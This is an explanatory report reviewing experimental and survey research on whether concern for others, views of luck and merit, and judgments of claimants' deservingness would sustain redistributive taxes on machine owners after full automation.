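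### Do the survey answers mean anything?

Survey answers can be insincere, so Fehr and colleagues checked their measure in several ways. Support for the policies in the survey was higher in cantons where a larger share of voters had backed them in the actual ballots, with a correlation of 0.61. Two years after the survey, the researchers gave the same people 20 francs each to keep or donate to civic groups, some campaigning for redistribution and others against it. Those who had supported the policies in 2017 gave more to the groups in favour and less to the groups against. The donations show that the survey answers reflected preferences people would give up money for, and that these preferences lasted at least two years. They are not a separate test of whether the three types differ.

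The researchers also asked about choosing federal judges by lot from a pool of qualified candidates, a proposal unrelated to income. A person's type did not predict support for it. This makes it unlikely that generous people say yes to everything or take more interest in politics.

### Helping the poor and cutting top incomes

Altruistic and inequality-averse participants were about equally supportive of the minimum wage and basic income, which most participants saw as ways of helping people with low incomes. They differed over the salary cap and the minimum tax rates, which most participants saw as ways of reducing high incomes. Inequality-averse participants clearly supported these measures more than selfish participants did. The altruists' extra support was about half as large and could have been due to chance.

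This fits how altruists behaved with the stranger's money. They paid to raise a low payoff but refused to pay just to reduce a high one, and a salary cap can reduce a manager's pay without giving anyone else more money. *Fairness and Tax Morale in Developing Countries* cites similar work by Cavaillé and Trump, who found that support for taking from the rich, which they link to whether people expect to benefit, is distinct from support for giving to the poor, which they link to empathy.

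A campaign to tax the owners of machines would therefore probably do better if voters could see where the money went. If it mainly promised to shrink the owners' fortunes, it would appeal to about half of these Swiss voters, who favour equality, but risk losing another third, who might well support the same tax if it paid for other people's incomes.

Concern for others can also reduce support for redistribution. Inequality-averse people and altruists were less supportive if they believed that success comes from effort, and more supportive if they believed it comes from luck and inheritance. Among selfish people, neither belief made a detectable difference. Fehr and colleagues conclude that these beliefs matter only to people who already care about others. This makes sense, since a selfish person has no reason to ask whether the rich deserve their money. But with 121 selfish people, the estimates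 are too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one found among inequality-averse people.

### Why some people prefer taxes to charity

In *Inequality aversion predicts support for public and private redistribution*, Epper, Fehr and colleagues (2024) separately measured how much about 9,000 Danes aged 20 to 64 disliked being ahead of others and being behind them. In one choice, a participant could take 212 kroner and leave a stranger 112, or give up 24 kroner to raise the stranger's payoff by 76, so that both got 188. In another, the participant could take 212 kroner while the stranger got 264, or give up 24 kroner to reduce the stranger's payoff by 76, so that both again got 188.

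The researchers asked participants whether "the government should do more to reduce differences in income levels", and 55 per cent agreed. They used tax records to identify the roughly 12 per cent who had donated to humanitarian aid in 2017. Charities report these donations directly to the tax authority, so participants could not exaggerate their generosity. The table compares people at the top and bottom of each scale who are otherwise similar.

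| From bottom to top of the scale | Supports more redistribution | Donated to humanitarian aid |
|---|---|---|
| Dislike of being ahead | +9.8 points | +7.9 points |
| Dislike of being behind | +9.6 points | −5.6 points |
| Income | −25.2 points | +4.5 points |

People who dislike being ahead of others and people who dislike being behind both tend to support public redistribution, but those who dislike being ahead tend to give more to charity, while those who dislike being behind tend to give less. Kreiner, one of the researchers, explains why in the University of Copenhagen's *Rich and poor both willing to pay for more equality* (2024). A tax that takes more from the rich brings them closer to everyone else, so a person who dislikes being behind may accept paying some of it. A donation leaves that person even further behind the people above them.

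A tax on the owners of machines can draw support both from people who dislike being ahead and from people who dislike being behind. That would be a strong reason to choose the tax if the alternative were relying on the owners' gifts. But disliking being behind does not reliably lead people to support help for the poor. When Epper and colleagues asked whether the government should do more for particular groups, such as poor, unemployed or disabled people, those who disliked being ahead were more likely to agree. Disliking being behind mostly made no clear difference.

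Epper and colleagues found similar effects in the low-, middle- and high-income groups of their Danish sample, whereas the Swiss study found an effect only among people with higher incomes. The Danish sample is about ten times larger, which makes the absence of any effect among poorer people look doubtful. Alternatively, a general question about income differences may pick up attitudes that don't show when people consider specific policies. Either way, both studies find an effect among the people likely to pay for redistribution, who matter more to the argument from concern.

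### Compassion, envy and fairness

Sznycer, Lopez Seale and colleagues (2017) doubt that any general wish for equality explains support for redistribution. *Support for redistribution is shaped by compassion, envy, and self-interest* reports their 13 studies with 6,024 people in the United States, Britain, India and Israel. The psychologists propose that people think about redistribution as if it involved only themselves, someone needier and someone better off. Compassion would then govern people's response to the needier person, and envy their response to the richer one.

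In all four countries, people supported redistribution more if they were more compassionate, were more envious or expected to gain from higher taxes on the wealthy. Each factor was associated with support when the researchers held the other two constant. The standardised effects ranged from 0.28 to 0.39 for compassion, 0.18 to 0.30 for expected gain, and 0.10 to 0.14 for envy. Together, the three factors explained 13 to 28 per cent of the variation in support.

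Sznycer and colleagues found that only compassion reliably predicted whether people had given money, food or other help to the poor in the past year. They also asked participants in three countries to choose between two taxes. In the American version, the richest 1 per cent paid an extra 10 per cent of their income under one tax, which gave the poor an additional $200 million a year. Under the other, they paid an extra 50 per cent, but the poor received only an additional $100 million because the rich had earned less. Between 14 and 18 per cent of participants in each country chose the higher tax, and envy was the only reliable predictor of that choice.

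So far these results look much like those of the Danish study. Compassion, like the dislike of being ahead, goes with support for taxes and with private giving. Envy, like the dislike of being behind, goes with support for taxes but not with charity.

The disagreement is over fairness. Sznycer and colleagues gave Americans seven choices that affected two other people's payoffs but not their own. If their own payoff was $100, the fair option might give the others $120 and $80, the compassionate one $165 and $100, and the envious one $30 and $70. People who chose the fair option more often were no more likely to support redistribution. How strongly people felt that the same rules should apply to everyone still predicted support in only one of three studies after the researchers accounted for the other motives.

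That does not refute the Swiss and Danish results. Participants in this test gave up nothing whichever option they chose, so a selfish person could pick any of them, and an altruist who strongly supports redistribution would probably choose the compassionate one. Both would make a link between fairness and political views harder to detect. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because Sznycer and colleagues removed the compassionate option in four follow-up studies and still found an effect of fairness in only one. They also found an effect in another version, where the fair option gave the rich, the poor and the participant the same amount. Both effects were much smaller than those of the other three motives.

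More importantly, they tested only two meanings of fairness and say that others may well matter. Neither meaning concerned whether anyone had earned the money. *Politics of Envy*, by Neerdaels, Blatz and Crusius (2026), suggests that this omission is serious. In two American surveys, with 400 and 793 people, those who believed that hard work usually leads to success supported redistribution much less. Once the researchers controlled for that belief, malicious envy (a wish for superior people to lose their advantages) made practically no difference to support.

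The effect of compassion has replicated better than that of envy. In *Who supports redistribution*, Lin and Bates repeated the original design with 206 British people and found an effect of 0.37 for compassion and 0.20 for self-interest, close to the earlier figures. This gives some support to the argument that concern for others would sustain redistribution, which depends on voters wanting other people to receive the money.

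### Does concern cause the votes?

Nearly all of these findings are correlations. People who share money with strangers also support redistribution, but a left-wing upbringing might produce both, or people who have supported redistribution for years might learn to split money equally. The placebo vote doesn't settle this, because choosing judges by lot is not an obvious left-right issue. Adding party to the analysis doesn't settle it either. In the American sample of Sznycer and colleagues, compassion, envy and self-interest together explained 28 per cent of the differences in support and party alone explained 34 per cent, but much of what they explained overlapped. This could be because compassion leads people to join a party, or because party members learn to describe themselves as compassionate.

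An experiment can show cause, and Neerdaels and colleagues ran one with 794 Americans. Participants imagined a village where Alex was one of the richest residents. Half of them also read that Alex had become rich through hard work and that everyone agreed the success was deserved. In that half, average support for taking money from people like Alex and giving it to the poor was 2.96, compared with 3.31 in the other half, a difference of a little over a quarter of a standard deviation. So beliefs about who deserves money can change support for redistribution, at least in a hypothetical case. But the same story also reduced envy, and Neerdaels and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't design the experiment to separate the effect of envy from that of deservingness.

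No study has made a random group of voters more altruistic and then observed how they vote, so the correlations don't establish that concern for others causes support for redistribution. Even if it does cause some of the support, the correlations come from places where most adults earn wages and taxes take a familiar share of their income. We can't infer from them whether rich people who accept today's taxes would accept much larger ones, or whether a government would do what voters who support redistribution want.

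### A vote costs less than a gift

Most people who want the government to help the poor could give more to the poor themselves. The economist Gordon Tullock offered an explanation in 1971. Giving $100 to charity costs the giver $100, but voting for a law that takes $100 from everyone for the same charity costs a voter $100 only if that one vote decides the result, which almost never happens. *Experimental Evidence on Expressive Voting* (Tyran and Wagner, 2016) cites an estimate that the average voter in the 2008 American presidential election had a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding it. At those odds, voting for a tax that would cost you $100,000 has an expected cost of less than a fifth of a cent.

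A small chance of deciding the election reduces the expected benefit to the poor just as much as the expected cost to the voter, so people who care only about results should vote the same way whatever the odds. But if they also enjoy voting for a good cause, which economists call expressive voting, that pleasure doesn't depend on the odds, and in a large election it could outweigh everything else. If expressive voting is common, people who would give little of their own money might still vote for large transfers.

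The evidence is mixed. Sobel and Wagner's *Expressive Voting and Government Redistribution* (2004) found that governments spent more on transfers where a single vote was less likely to decide the election, which supports Tullock. But places with larger electorates or safer elections also differ in other ways that could affect spending. Feddersen, Gailmard and Sandroni (2009) varied the odds directly in an experiment with 104 people, in which a computer picked one voter at random to decide for a whole group. As the chance of being picked fell, a larger share of the votes, though still less than half, went to the option that was fairer and better for the group as a whole. Much of the change came from selfish voters abstaining, because voting carried a small fee.

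Tyran found something different in 2004, when 220 students voted on whether to donate about $10 each to charity. According to the abstract of *Voting when Money and Morals Conflict*, expressive voting was common, but its low cost didn't explain how people voted. Students were more willing to approve the donation when they expected others to approve it, whether or not they thought their own vote would matter. In a later study of 418 people by Bischoff and Egbert, participants voted for donations more often when they thought the charity was important, when other people liked it, and when their own vote seemed unlikely to decide the outcome. Tyran and Wagner note that the study did not compare the strength of these motives.

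People therefore plausibly vote more generously than they give, though nobody has a good estimate of how much more. If Tyran is right that voters follow one another, support for transfers could reinforce itself while they are popular, but could also collapse quickly. One vote is so unlikely to change the result that people can vote to express their opinions with almost no expected effect on their own income. This helps transfers only if voters want to express sympathy. Someone who thinks that the owners of machines have earned their money, or that people without jobs are lazy, can vote against transfers just as easily. A very rich owner has more reason to consider the full cost of the tax, because their campaign spending may change the result.

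## Is income from luck or capital seen as less deserved than wages?

Voters who care about other people may still refuse to tax someone who seems to have earned a fortune. Full automation could weaken that objection, because most income would come from owning machines and hardly any from working. Trammell and Patel argue that redistribution should therefore get easier, as long as democracy lasts. Governments would no longer need to let people keep most of their earnings to encourage hard work and entrepreneurship. Drawing on the economist Thomas Piketty, they add that people regard inequality from capital, especially inherited capital, as less just than inequality from labour. A state might then equalise capital income without making people fear for their rights in general.

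This assumes that people would see the owners' income as luck, or at least as unearned. Economists have tested both how people treat luck and whether they treat income from capital differently from wages.

### How a spectator experiment works

In a dictator game, the person dividing the money also wants it, so selfishness gets mixed up with views about fairness. A spectator experiment gives the decision to a third person with nothing at stake. Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden, in *Cutthroat capitalism versus cuddly socialism*, used one to compare Americans with Norwegians. It had four steps:

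1. Workers on an online job site did short tasks for a fixed $2 and heard that they might earn more.
2. The researchers paired workers who had done the same task, and assigned $6 to one and nothing to the other.
3. A spectator learned why one worker had the $6, and could leave it there or move some or all of it to the other worker.
4. The workers received whatever the spectator decided, without learning who had started with the $6.

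Each spectator saw one of three versions, chosen at random. In the luck version, a lottery decided who got the $6. In the performance version, the more productive worker got it. The costly version also used a lottery, but redistributing took $2 from the winner for every $1 it gave the other worker, so an equal split left each worker with $2 instead of $3.

The researchers assume that spectators want to be fair but dislike waste, which leads them to choose

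*y* = *f* − *c*/*β*

Here *y* is the share that goes to the worker who started with nothing, *f* is the share the spectator considers fair, *c* is the cost of moving money, and *β* is how much fairness matters compared with waste. When moving money is free, *y* equals *f*, so the spectator's choice shows what they think is fair. Comparing the luck and performance versions shows whether the fair share depends on where the money came from, while comparing the two lotteries shows how much people mind waste.

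### What Americans and Norwegians chose

About 1,000 adults from each country acted as spectators.

| | United States | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Split equally after a lottery | 53.5% | 78.4% |
| Split equally after a costly lottery | 58.1% | 76.0% |
| Split equally when performance decided | 15.3% | 35.6% |
| *Estimated fairness views* | | |
| Egalitarian | 15.3% | 35.6% |
| Meritocratic | 37.5% | 42.5% |
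| Libertarian | 29.4% | 13.8% |
| None of these | 17.8% | 8.1% |

Each person saw only one version, so the researchers compared groups to estimate how many people held each fairness view. They counted people as egalitarians if they split the money equally even when performance had decided who got it, and as libertarians if they left all of it with the lottery winner. The share of meritocrats is the share who favoured the better performer minus the share who favoured the lottery winner.

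Americans accepted more inequality than Norwegians in every version because they are twice as likely to be libertarians and less than half as likely to be egalitarians, not because they care more about merit. On a scale from 0 (an equal split) to 1 (one worker gets everything), even Americans who weren't conservative averaged 0.40, compared with 0.32 for Norwegian conservatives.

These figures give a rough idea of how far automation could change opinion. Suppose everyone now believes that the rich performed better, and later comes to believe that the owners of machines were lucky. If people judged real incomes as they judged the $6, the share in favour of an equal split would rise from 15 to 54 per cent in the United States and from 36 to 78 per cent in Norway. This shift is large, but it would produce only a narrow majority among Americans. It is probably an overestimate, because many people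 already think luck matters and because spectators gave away somebody else's money.

Spectators in the performance version knew only which worker had been more productive, not by how much or whether the difference came from effort or talent. That was enough to make most of them abandon an equal split. Owners of machines may therefore keep much of the public's support without a very strong claim to have earned their income.

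### Luck and merit in 60 countries

The United States and Norway are both rich Western democracies, but *Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment with more than 65,000 people in 60 countries. Gallup collected the data in 2018, and the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published the study in September 2026. Spectators could leave the $6 with one worker, split it $4.50 to $1.50, or share it equally. In the costly version, half of any money taken from the lottery winner was lost.

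Il Sole 24 Ore's *A global geography of justice* gives the working paper's worldwide averages. On the same scale from 0 to 1, spectators left inequality of 0.37 after a lottery, 0.42 after a lottery when half of any money they redistributed would be lost, and 0.68 when performance had decided. Switching from luck to performance therefore raised the inequality they left about six times as much as the loss did.

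The newspaper also reports that about half of all people lean towards meritocracy, 30 per cent towards egalitarianism and just under 20 per cent towards libertarianism. These shares don't fit its own averages. No spectator can create inequality above 1, so an average of 0.37 after a lottery means that at least 37 per cent of people left some inequality in place. Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2022), in *Attitudes to inequality*, an earlier review that includes the 60-country data, count everyone who leaves inequality in place after a lottery as a libertarian. By the same reasoning, at least 68 per cent accepted some inequality when performance had decided, so at most 32 per cent can be egalitarians. If 30 per cent are egalitarians and at least 37 per cent are libertarians, no more than a third can be meritocrats.

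Meritocrats are much more common in rich countries. In the 2022 review, Almås and colleagues report a correlation of 0.62 between the share of meritocrats in a country and the logarithm of its national income per person, and find few meritocrats in China, India and many poorer countries. According to AlphaGalileo's *Luck or merit?*, a press release about the published study, most people in China and India opposed redistributing gains that came from chance. So persuading people in these two countries, which have about a third of the world's population, that the owners of machines were merely lucky might do little to increase support for redistribution.

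It is not clear why people there accept luck more readily. In Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay?*, Tungodden says that "luck" may not mean the same thing everywhere, since in some cultures everything that happens has a meaning. *Fair or Unfair?*, from the Norwegian School of Economics (NHH), describes another possible reason. Adults in Shanghai believed more strongly than Norwegians that children should learn that life is not always fair, and people with a stronger belief in this were more willing to let one child receive more than another.

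Believing that income comes from luck also may not be enough to make people redistribute it. In the 60-country study, Almås and colleagues found that people worldwide already believe luck plays a greater role than merit in creating inequality. If that belief were enough, the world should already be redistributing much more than it does. The belief helps to explain both people's policy views and how much their governments redistribute, but it matters more to some people than to others. In *Fairness and Support for Redistribution*, Harrs and Sterba (2025) combined experiments and surveys in the United States and five European countries. Believing that income reflects merit strongly predicted the policy views of meritocrats, but was less predictive for everyone else. This makes sense, because egalitarians want to share the money and libertarians want its owner to keep it, whether or not it reflects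 merit.

### A worker against an investor

A lottery is a poor model of capital income, because people who receive dividends usually own something that helped to produce them. In *On the relative deservingness of capital and labor*, Schneider, Valero and Weber (2026) asked 558 Americans to compare a dollar from working with a dollar from investing. Most considered the dollar from working more deserved, though many considered the two equally deserved. But people might favour the dollar from working because they think investors are already rich or dishonest, not because they object to investment income itself.

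To remove such differences, the researchers designed a project in which a worker and an investor contributed on nearly identical terms:

1. Everyone spent six minutes positioning sliders on a screen and earned $1.20.
2. The researchers put people in pairs and randomly made one the worker and the other the investor.
3. The worker could contribute up to three units of work, each of which meant two more minutes of the same task. The investor could contribute up to three units of money, each worth 40 cents, which was the pay for two minutes of the task.
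4. The project earned 2.5 × *K*ᵖ × *L*¹⁻ᵖ dollars, where *K* is the number of units of money, *L* is the number of units of work, and *p* sets how productive money is compared with work. If *p* is 0.5, they are equally productive.
5. A spectator, who knew all of this, divided the earnings.

The 803 American spectators broadly matched the population in age, sex and ethnicity. Each made 27 choices, one for every combination of inputs and productivity that could earn money, and the choice that matched what the pair had actually done took effect. If spectators thought work and money equally deserving, a worker who put in two units against the investor's one would get the same share as an investor who put in two against the worker's one. Over all 27 choices, workers and investors would each get half.

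Spectators gave workers 52 per cent on average and investors 48 per cent. About 64 per cent of spectators gave more to workers and 36 per cent more to investors. Nobody's choices averaged exactly half, so both groups include people who leaned only slightly. A tenth of spectators gave workers more than 61 per cent, and another tenth gave them less than 47 per cent.

The preference for workers was stronger in Switzerland, where 1,109 eligible voters from the German- and French-speaking regions each made four choices in a simpler version of the experiment, with productivity always equal. Workers received 55.6 per cent of the money and investors 44.4 per cent, a gap of 11.2 points. Seventy per cent of spectators gave more to the worker. About 16 per cent gave the worker more than two-thirds, while under 3 per cent gave the worker less than one-third.

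People therefore tend to see income from investing as less deserved, but in the United States the effect is small, partly because Schneider and colleagues deliberately removed most of the grounds for resenting capital income. Their investors had earned all their money by doing the same dull task as the workers, so the gap measures only the difference between contributing money and contributing work. People may object far more to a billionaire who inherited shares. The design also removed most of the risk from investing, so people may object less to a founder who took risks.

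### The Swiss vote on taxing capital income

The Swiss experiment took place just before a national referendum on whether to tax capital income above a threshold at 1.5 times the rate for labour income and use the money to reduce taxes on people with low and medium wages. The proposal's sponsors suggested a threshold of about 100,000 francs a year. When Schneider and colleagues collected their data, polls showed 46 per cent in favour and 45 per cent against. Support then fell, and 35.1 per cent voted yes on 26 September 2021.

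Spectators who gave more to workers were more likely to support the proposal. A difference of one standard deviation in the share they gave workers was associated with about 0.15 standard deviations more support, or 0.08 after controlling for income, wealth, politics and other characteristics. They also gave more of a 3-franc donation to the committee campaigning for the proposal, and were more likely to report having voted yes in a later survey disguised to look unrelated. Districts where spectators favoured workers more also had slightly more yes votes, but that evidence is weak because many districts had only a few spectators.

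Even so, among spectators who favoured the worker and later reported a vote, 55 per cent had voted no. To find out why, the researchers surveyed 637 of the original participants again in 2023. On average, respondents saw investing as riskier than working and less important for productivity, and investors as richer, less honest and less generous than workers. Support for taxing capital was higher among those who expected the tax to have better effects on their own finances, on investment and on unemployment, and lower among those who thought investors honest or believed that wealth comes from hard work.

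So a majority can think wages are more deserved than capital income and still refuse to tax capital income more heavily. In the American study, favouring workers predicted support for higher taxes on capital income but had no clear link with support for higher taxes on millionaires. A campaign that relied on this feeling would probably need to target capital income rather than high incomes in general.

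### What if owning counts as contributing?

Spectators in the American study cared much more about how much each person had put in than about whether it was work or money. Schneider and colleagues found that this formula described their choices reasonably well:

worker's share = 0.43 × ½ + 0.55 × *L*/(*L* + *K*) + 0.02 × (1 − *p*) + 0.02

Splitting equally has a weight of 0.43, each person's share of the inputs has a weight of 0.55, and the relative productivity of work has a weight of only 0.02. Contributing work instead of money adds a bonus of 0.02. If an investor puts in three units and a worker one, and both are equally productive, the worker gets 38 per cent and the investor 62 per cent. The bonus for working is far too small to outweigh the investor's larger contribution.

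Full automation would be an extreme version of this, in which the owner provides everything and the other person nothing. Spectators never faced that choice, because a project without any work earned nothing. Extending the formula to a project that needs only money gives the person who contributed nothing a little under a quarter of the income. This extrapolates far beyond the data, and people might give less or more. Nearly all of that amount comes from the wish for equal shares, and hardly any from the view that capital income is undeserved.

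Owners could also argue that they took a risk. In the 2022 review, Almås and colleagues describe a 2007 experiment in which students chose how much to invest and then earned a rate of return that was outside their control. If two people invest *a*₁ and *a*₂, and each unit returns *r*₁ or *r*₂, the three fairness views give the first person these shares of the total:

- Egalitarian: ½
- Meritocratic: *a*₁/(*a*₁ + *a*₂)
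- Libertarian: *a*₁*r*₁/(*a*₁*r*₁ + *a*₂*r*₂)

Suppose two people each invest $1,000, and one of them ends up with 50 times as much as the other. A meritocrat would split the total equally, because they made the same choice and the difference was luck, while a libertarian would let the luckier one keep 98 per cent of it. If the other person had invested nothing, the meritocrat would agree with the libertarian that the investor should keep everything.

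An early shareholder in an AI company might therefore look lucky compared with someone who backed a company that failed, but deserving compared with someone who never bought shares. Unlike a household with less than $600 to its name, the students could all choose to invest. None of these experiments tested the important question of whether meritocrats would make allowances for people who can't.

### Money that someone else earned

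The first owners can say they built or risked something to get their wealth. Trammell and Patel expect that after full automation, a child's place in the wealth distribution will depend on how much the parents own per child and how much of it they pass on. Most owners would eventually be heirs. A meritocrat comparing an heir with someone who inherited nothing would see that neither had earned the money, which seems to call for an equal split.

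Günther and Freyer, in *Passive Inequality and the Dilemma of Meritocracy*, point out that this leaves out the person who earned the money. Taking it from the heir overrides the wishes of the person who worked for it, so a meritocrat has to be unfair to one of them. They tested how people resolve this dilemma in a broadly representative sample of 543 Americans.

In their experiment, two people received unequal shares of $10. Either they had worked themselves, or each had a real-life friend who had worked on their behalf. The shares depended either on a random draw or on how many tasks each worker had completed. Every spectator judged all four combinations and could redivide the money at no cost.

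Spectators removed about 80 per cent of the inequality when a random draw had decided the shares, but only 5 per cent when people's own work had decided them. When the work of people's friends had decided the shares, spectators removed 8 per cent. Although the recipients had done no work for this money, spectators treated it almost exactly like money people had earned themselves.

Günther and Freyer model each choice as a weighted average of what is fair to the workers and what is fair to their friends. Complete fairness to the friends would remove all of the inequality and fairness to the workers about 5 per cent of it, so removing 8 per cent implies a weight of only about 3 per cent on fairness to the friends. The presence of libertarians cannot explain this low weight, because 76 per cent of the spectators were meritocrats when they judged people who had worked for themselves. Many of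 those who noticed the conflict between the two kinds of fairness reasoned that neither friend was entitled to anything, so they might as well respect what the workers had achieved. Spectators who thought the workers wanted their own friends to get more also redistributed less.

This is the strongest evidence against the idea that people will see inherited machines as luck, but Günther and Freyer caution that they did not design the experiment to study inheritance. The sums were tiny, and the workers never decided whom to give their money to. The personal tie also seems to matter. In two earlier studies, where the money came from strangers, people's choices were much closer to their choices about money won by luck. We also don't know how long such a claim lasts. A claim based on a friend's work a few minutes ago is easier to respect than one based on a company that a great-grandparent founded,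 and if machines have since multiplied the fortune a thousandfold, it may no longer look like the result of anyone's effort.

### Suspicion of how the rich got rich

People can also see a fortune as undeserved because they disapprove of how its owner behaved. NHH's *New paper in PNAS* summarises a study in which Almås, Cappelen, Sørensen and Tungodden asked more than 26,000 people in 60 countries whether rich people got ahead of poor people by being more selfish. In most countries, the most common answer was to agree strongly. People who agreed were more likely to consider inequality in their country unfair and to want the government to reduce it. This held both within and between countries.

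If people took the same view of machine owners, it would help the case for redistribution, even where they accept income from luck. But the belief was much stronger in countries with extensive corruption and weak institutions, and weaker among people with higher incomes. It may therefore be least common among the owners, and in countries whose governments are honest enough to collect a large tax and pass it on. Like envy, it can also lead people to support taking money from the rich without caring much who receives it.

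### Does it help that nobody has to work?

Trammell and Patel also argue that high taxes on wages may discourage people from working, which matters much less if machines do the work. But the spectator experiments suggest that removing this drawback might win over few voters, because most people hardly seem to mind it. Americans were no less willing to split a lottery prize when doing so destroyed a third of it. In the 2022 review, Almås and colleagues report that making redistribution costly led people to accept more inequality in only about a third of the 60 countries.

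The Swiss referendum suggests that people do care about costs when these might affect their own jobs or the national economy. In an experiment, the person who loses a few dollars is a stranger, but a tax that drives away investment could hurt the voter. Full automation would weaken some of these worries and strengthen others. People without jobs would have no reason to fear that a tax would put them out of work. But Trammell and Patel acknowledge that taxing capital discourages saving, and that this would do more damage than it does now because growth would depend on accumulating machines. Owners could also move new investment abroad more easily.

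Trammell and Patel note that, under some simple assumptions, a flat consumption tax with the revenue paid out equally to everyone would not discourage saving. But it would not stop ownership from becoming more concentrated, so it would do little about the power that comes with concentrated ownership.

### Could views of fairness themselves change?

The calculations so far assume that the shares of egalitarians, meritocrats and libertarians would stay the same, but losing work might change them. The 2022 review by Almås and colleagues cites research by Barr and others, who found that people who had been unemployed were less willing to accept that someone had a claim to what they had earned. In a laboratory experiment by Cassar and Klein, people who had lost a contest later gave significantly more to others who lost in similar situations. If tens of millions of people lost their jobs, the experience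 alone might make the public more egalitarian. But the owners would not have had that experience, and in the review richer people were more likely to be meritocrats.

Evidence from children also suggests that these views could shift. Most Norwegian fifth-graders were egalitarian, while from seventh grade onwards the meritocratic view was the most common. The researchers couldn't tell whether this was because children's brains mature or because they spend years in institutions that reward performance. If institutions are the cause, children who never expect to earn a living might grow up more egalitarian than their parents. That would not necessarily happen everywhere, because some societies may teach children to accept inequality from luck long before they know what a job is. In the interview with Science Norway, Tungodden describes a follow-up study in which Chinese adults accepted almost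 as much inequality from luck between five-year-olds as they did between adults, while Norwegians accepted practically none.

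## Would people without work be seen as deserving help?

Voters may think that the owners of machines were merely lucky and still refuse to give the owners' money to people they consider lazy. So whether concern for others would sustain redistribution also depends on how voters judge the recipients. In the countries that most of this research covers, a claimant might find a job by trying harder.

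### How people judge claimants

The sociologist Wim van Oorschot (2000), in *Who should get what, and why*, proposed that people use five criteria to decide whether someone deserves help. Claimants have a stronger case if:

- they are not to blame for their hardship (control)
- they seem grateful and compliant (attitude)
- they have contributed in the past, or are trying to now (reciprocity)
- they resemble the person judging them, or belong to the same group (identity)
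- they cannot manage without help (need)

In *Making the difference in social Europe*, van Oorschot (2006) found that Europeans saw old people as most deserving of help, followed by sick and disabled people, unemployed people, and then immigrants. This order varied little between countries or social groups, and the criteria explain most of it. Nobody chooses to grow old, and most old people worked for decades and remind voters of their own parents. Illness is rarely a choice either. But people can easily suspect that an unemployed person lost their job through their own fault or could find another.

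Someone who loses a job to a machine is unemployed, so they start near the bottom of this ranking. But Van Oorschot found that people attach fewer conditions to their solidarity in richer countries, in countries with more unemployment, and where people trust each other and the state more. Full automation would make countries richer and leave far more people without jobs, so on this evidence people might attach fewer conditions. However, these countries differ in many other ways, and most adults had jobs even in those with the most unemployment.

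### Lazy and unlucky claimants

*The deserving and the undeserving* (Fink et al., 2023) contrasts a middle-aged woman whose employer goes bankrupt with a young man who quits a job because he doesn't like it. People tend to support benefits for claimants like her and reject them for claimants like him. Judging deservingness this way can be a mental shortcut that lets voters who know little about a benefit form an opinion from a hint about who is to blame.

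The political scientists Lene Aarøe and Michael Bang Petersen showed in 2014 how strongly hints about a person's willingness to work affect support for welfare. They asked Americans and Danes about welfare payments to a man. Some participants learned nothing else about him. Others read either that he was fit and healthy but had never had a regular job and didn't want one, or that he had always worked until an injury at work and was keen to return. Without a description, Danes were more supportive than Americans. Among participants who read the same description, Americans' and Danes' answers were practically indistinguishable.

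Danes and Americans therefore seem to apply much the same rule and to differ mainly in whom they picture as a claimant. That picture could change quickly if machines took the jobs of people they know. But the unlucky man in the experiment had a work record and a job to go back to. Someone who grows up after full automation would have neither, though not because of laziness.

The economists Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis, working partly with Christina Fong, explain such reactions by reciprocity. They argue that most people will give something up to help those who cooperate and to punish those who don't. On this view, Americans who dislike welfare mostly object to paying people who won't try, rather than to helping the poor. Fong's analysis of a 1998 Gallup survey supports this. People who blamed poverty on a lack of effort wanted less redistribution, and their own financial interests did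 not explain the difference.

Bowles and Gintis also argue that people want everyone to have a basic minimum, largely regardless of how they behave. If that is right, a payment that covers food and shelter would be fairly safe, and reciprocity would matter mainly for payments above that level. In a very rich economy, the difference between a basic minimum and a fair share could be enormous.

### What the poorest and richest Americans chose

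In *Trickle-Down Economics, Merit, and Redistribution*, Brunetti, Grimalda and Marino (2025) tested whether people care more about punishing idleness among the poor or rewarding effort among the rich. They recruited 1,200 Americans with household incomes below $30,000 and 1,146 with household incomes above $150,000, roughly the bottom and top fifths. Each participant acted as a spectator and made 16 choices about how much of $50 to move from an entrepreneur who earned over $100,000 a year to someone who earned under $10,000. The entrepreneur had earned the $50 by completing a short task. The recipient had no chance to do a task and started with $1.

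The descriptions of the two people changed from one choice to the next. The table shows how each change affected the share of the $50 that spectators moved to the recipient.

| Change in the description | Effect in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Recipient works under 6 hours a day, not over 10 | −3.04 |
| Entrepreneur works over 10 hours a day, not under 6 | −1.76 |
| Entrepreneur gave over $3,600 to charity last year, not under $20 | −1.29 |
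| Entrepreneur founded the firm, not inherited it | −0.48 |
| Firm has over 1,000 employees, not under 5 | no clear effect |
| Firm obtained over 180 patents last year, not none | no clear effect |

Brunetti and colleagues conclude that the wish to sanction the "undeserving poor" matters most for redistribution. Its effect was larger than that of anything else they varied, but still small. Spectators moved about 49 per cent of the money on average, or roughly $24.50, and gave about $1.50 less to a recipient who worked short hours. Even that difference may not reflect disapproval of idleness alone, because someone who works more than ten hours a day and still earns under $10,000 a year looks badly treated as well as hard-working.

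Every recipient did some work, so the experiment doesn't show how spectators would treat someone with no job. The money also didn't belong to the spectators. In an experiment that Brunetti and colleagues cite, a third of donors were willing to pay for information about the person they might help, and those who obtained it gave less to poor people they considered undeserving.

Rich spectators were more likely than poor ones to think that people are poor for reasons within their control (48 per cent compared with 27 per cent), but the two groups made very similar choices. Their average transfers differed by only a third of a percentage point, and both gave less to recipients who worked short hours. So having little money does not stop people from caring how hard others work. If most voters had no wages, they might still disagree about which of them deserved support.

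### If hardly anyone could find work

Full automation would remove the usual grounds for blaming people without jobs, because nobody could accuse them of turning down decent work. But voters might instead blame them for not saving or buying shares while wages lasted. That would be unfair to people who were children at the time, though the spectators who treated investing as a contribution would probably have some sympathy with the complaint.

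Need would be obvious at first, because people with neither wages nor wealth would have nothing to live on. It becomes a weaker argument as payments grow. Barnett and colleagues think the US government could afford to pay each adult $150,000 a year, which is far more than anyone needs, so voters who care only about need would have no reason to insist on that much. Claimants' attitude could also reduce support, because people prefer claimants who are grateful, and those who demand a share of the machines' income as a right may not seem grateful.

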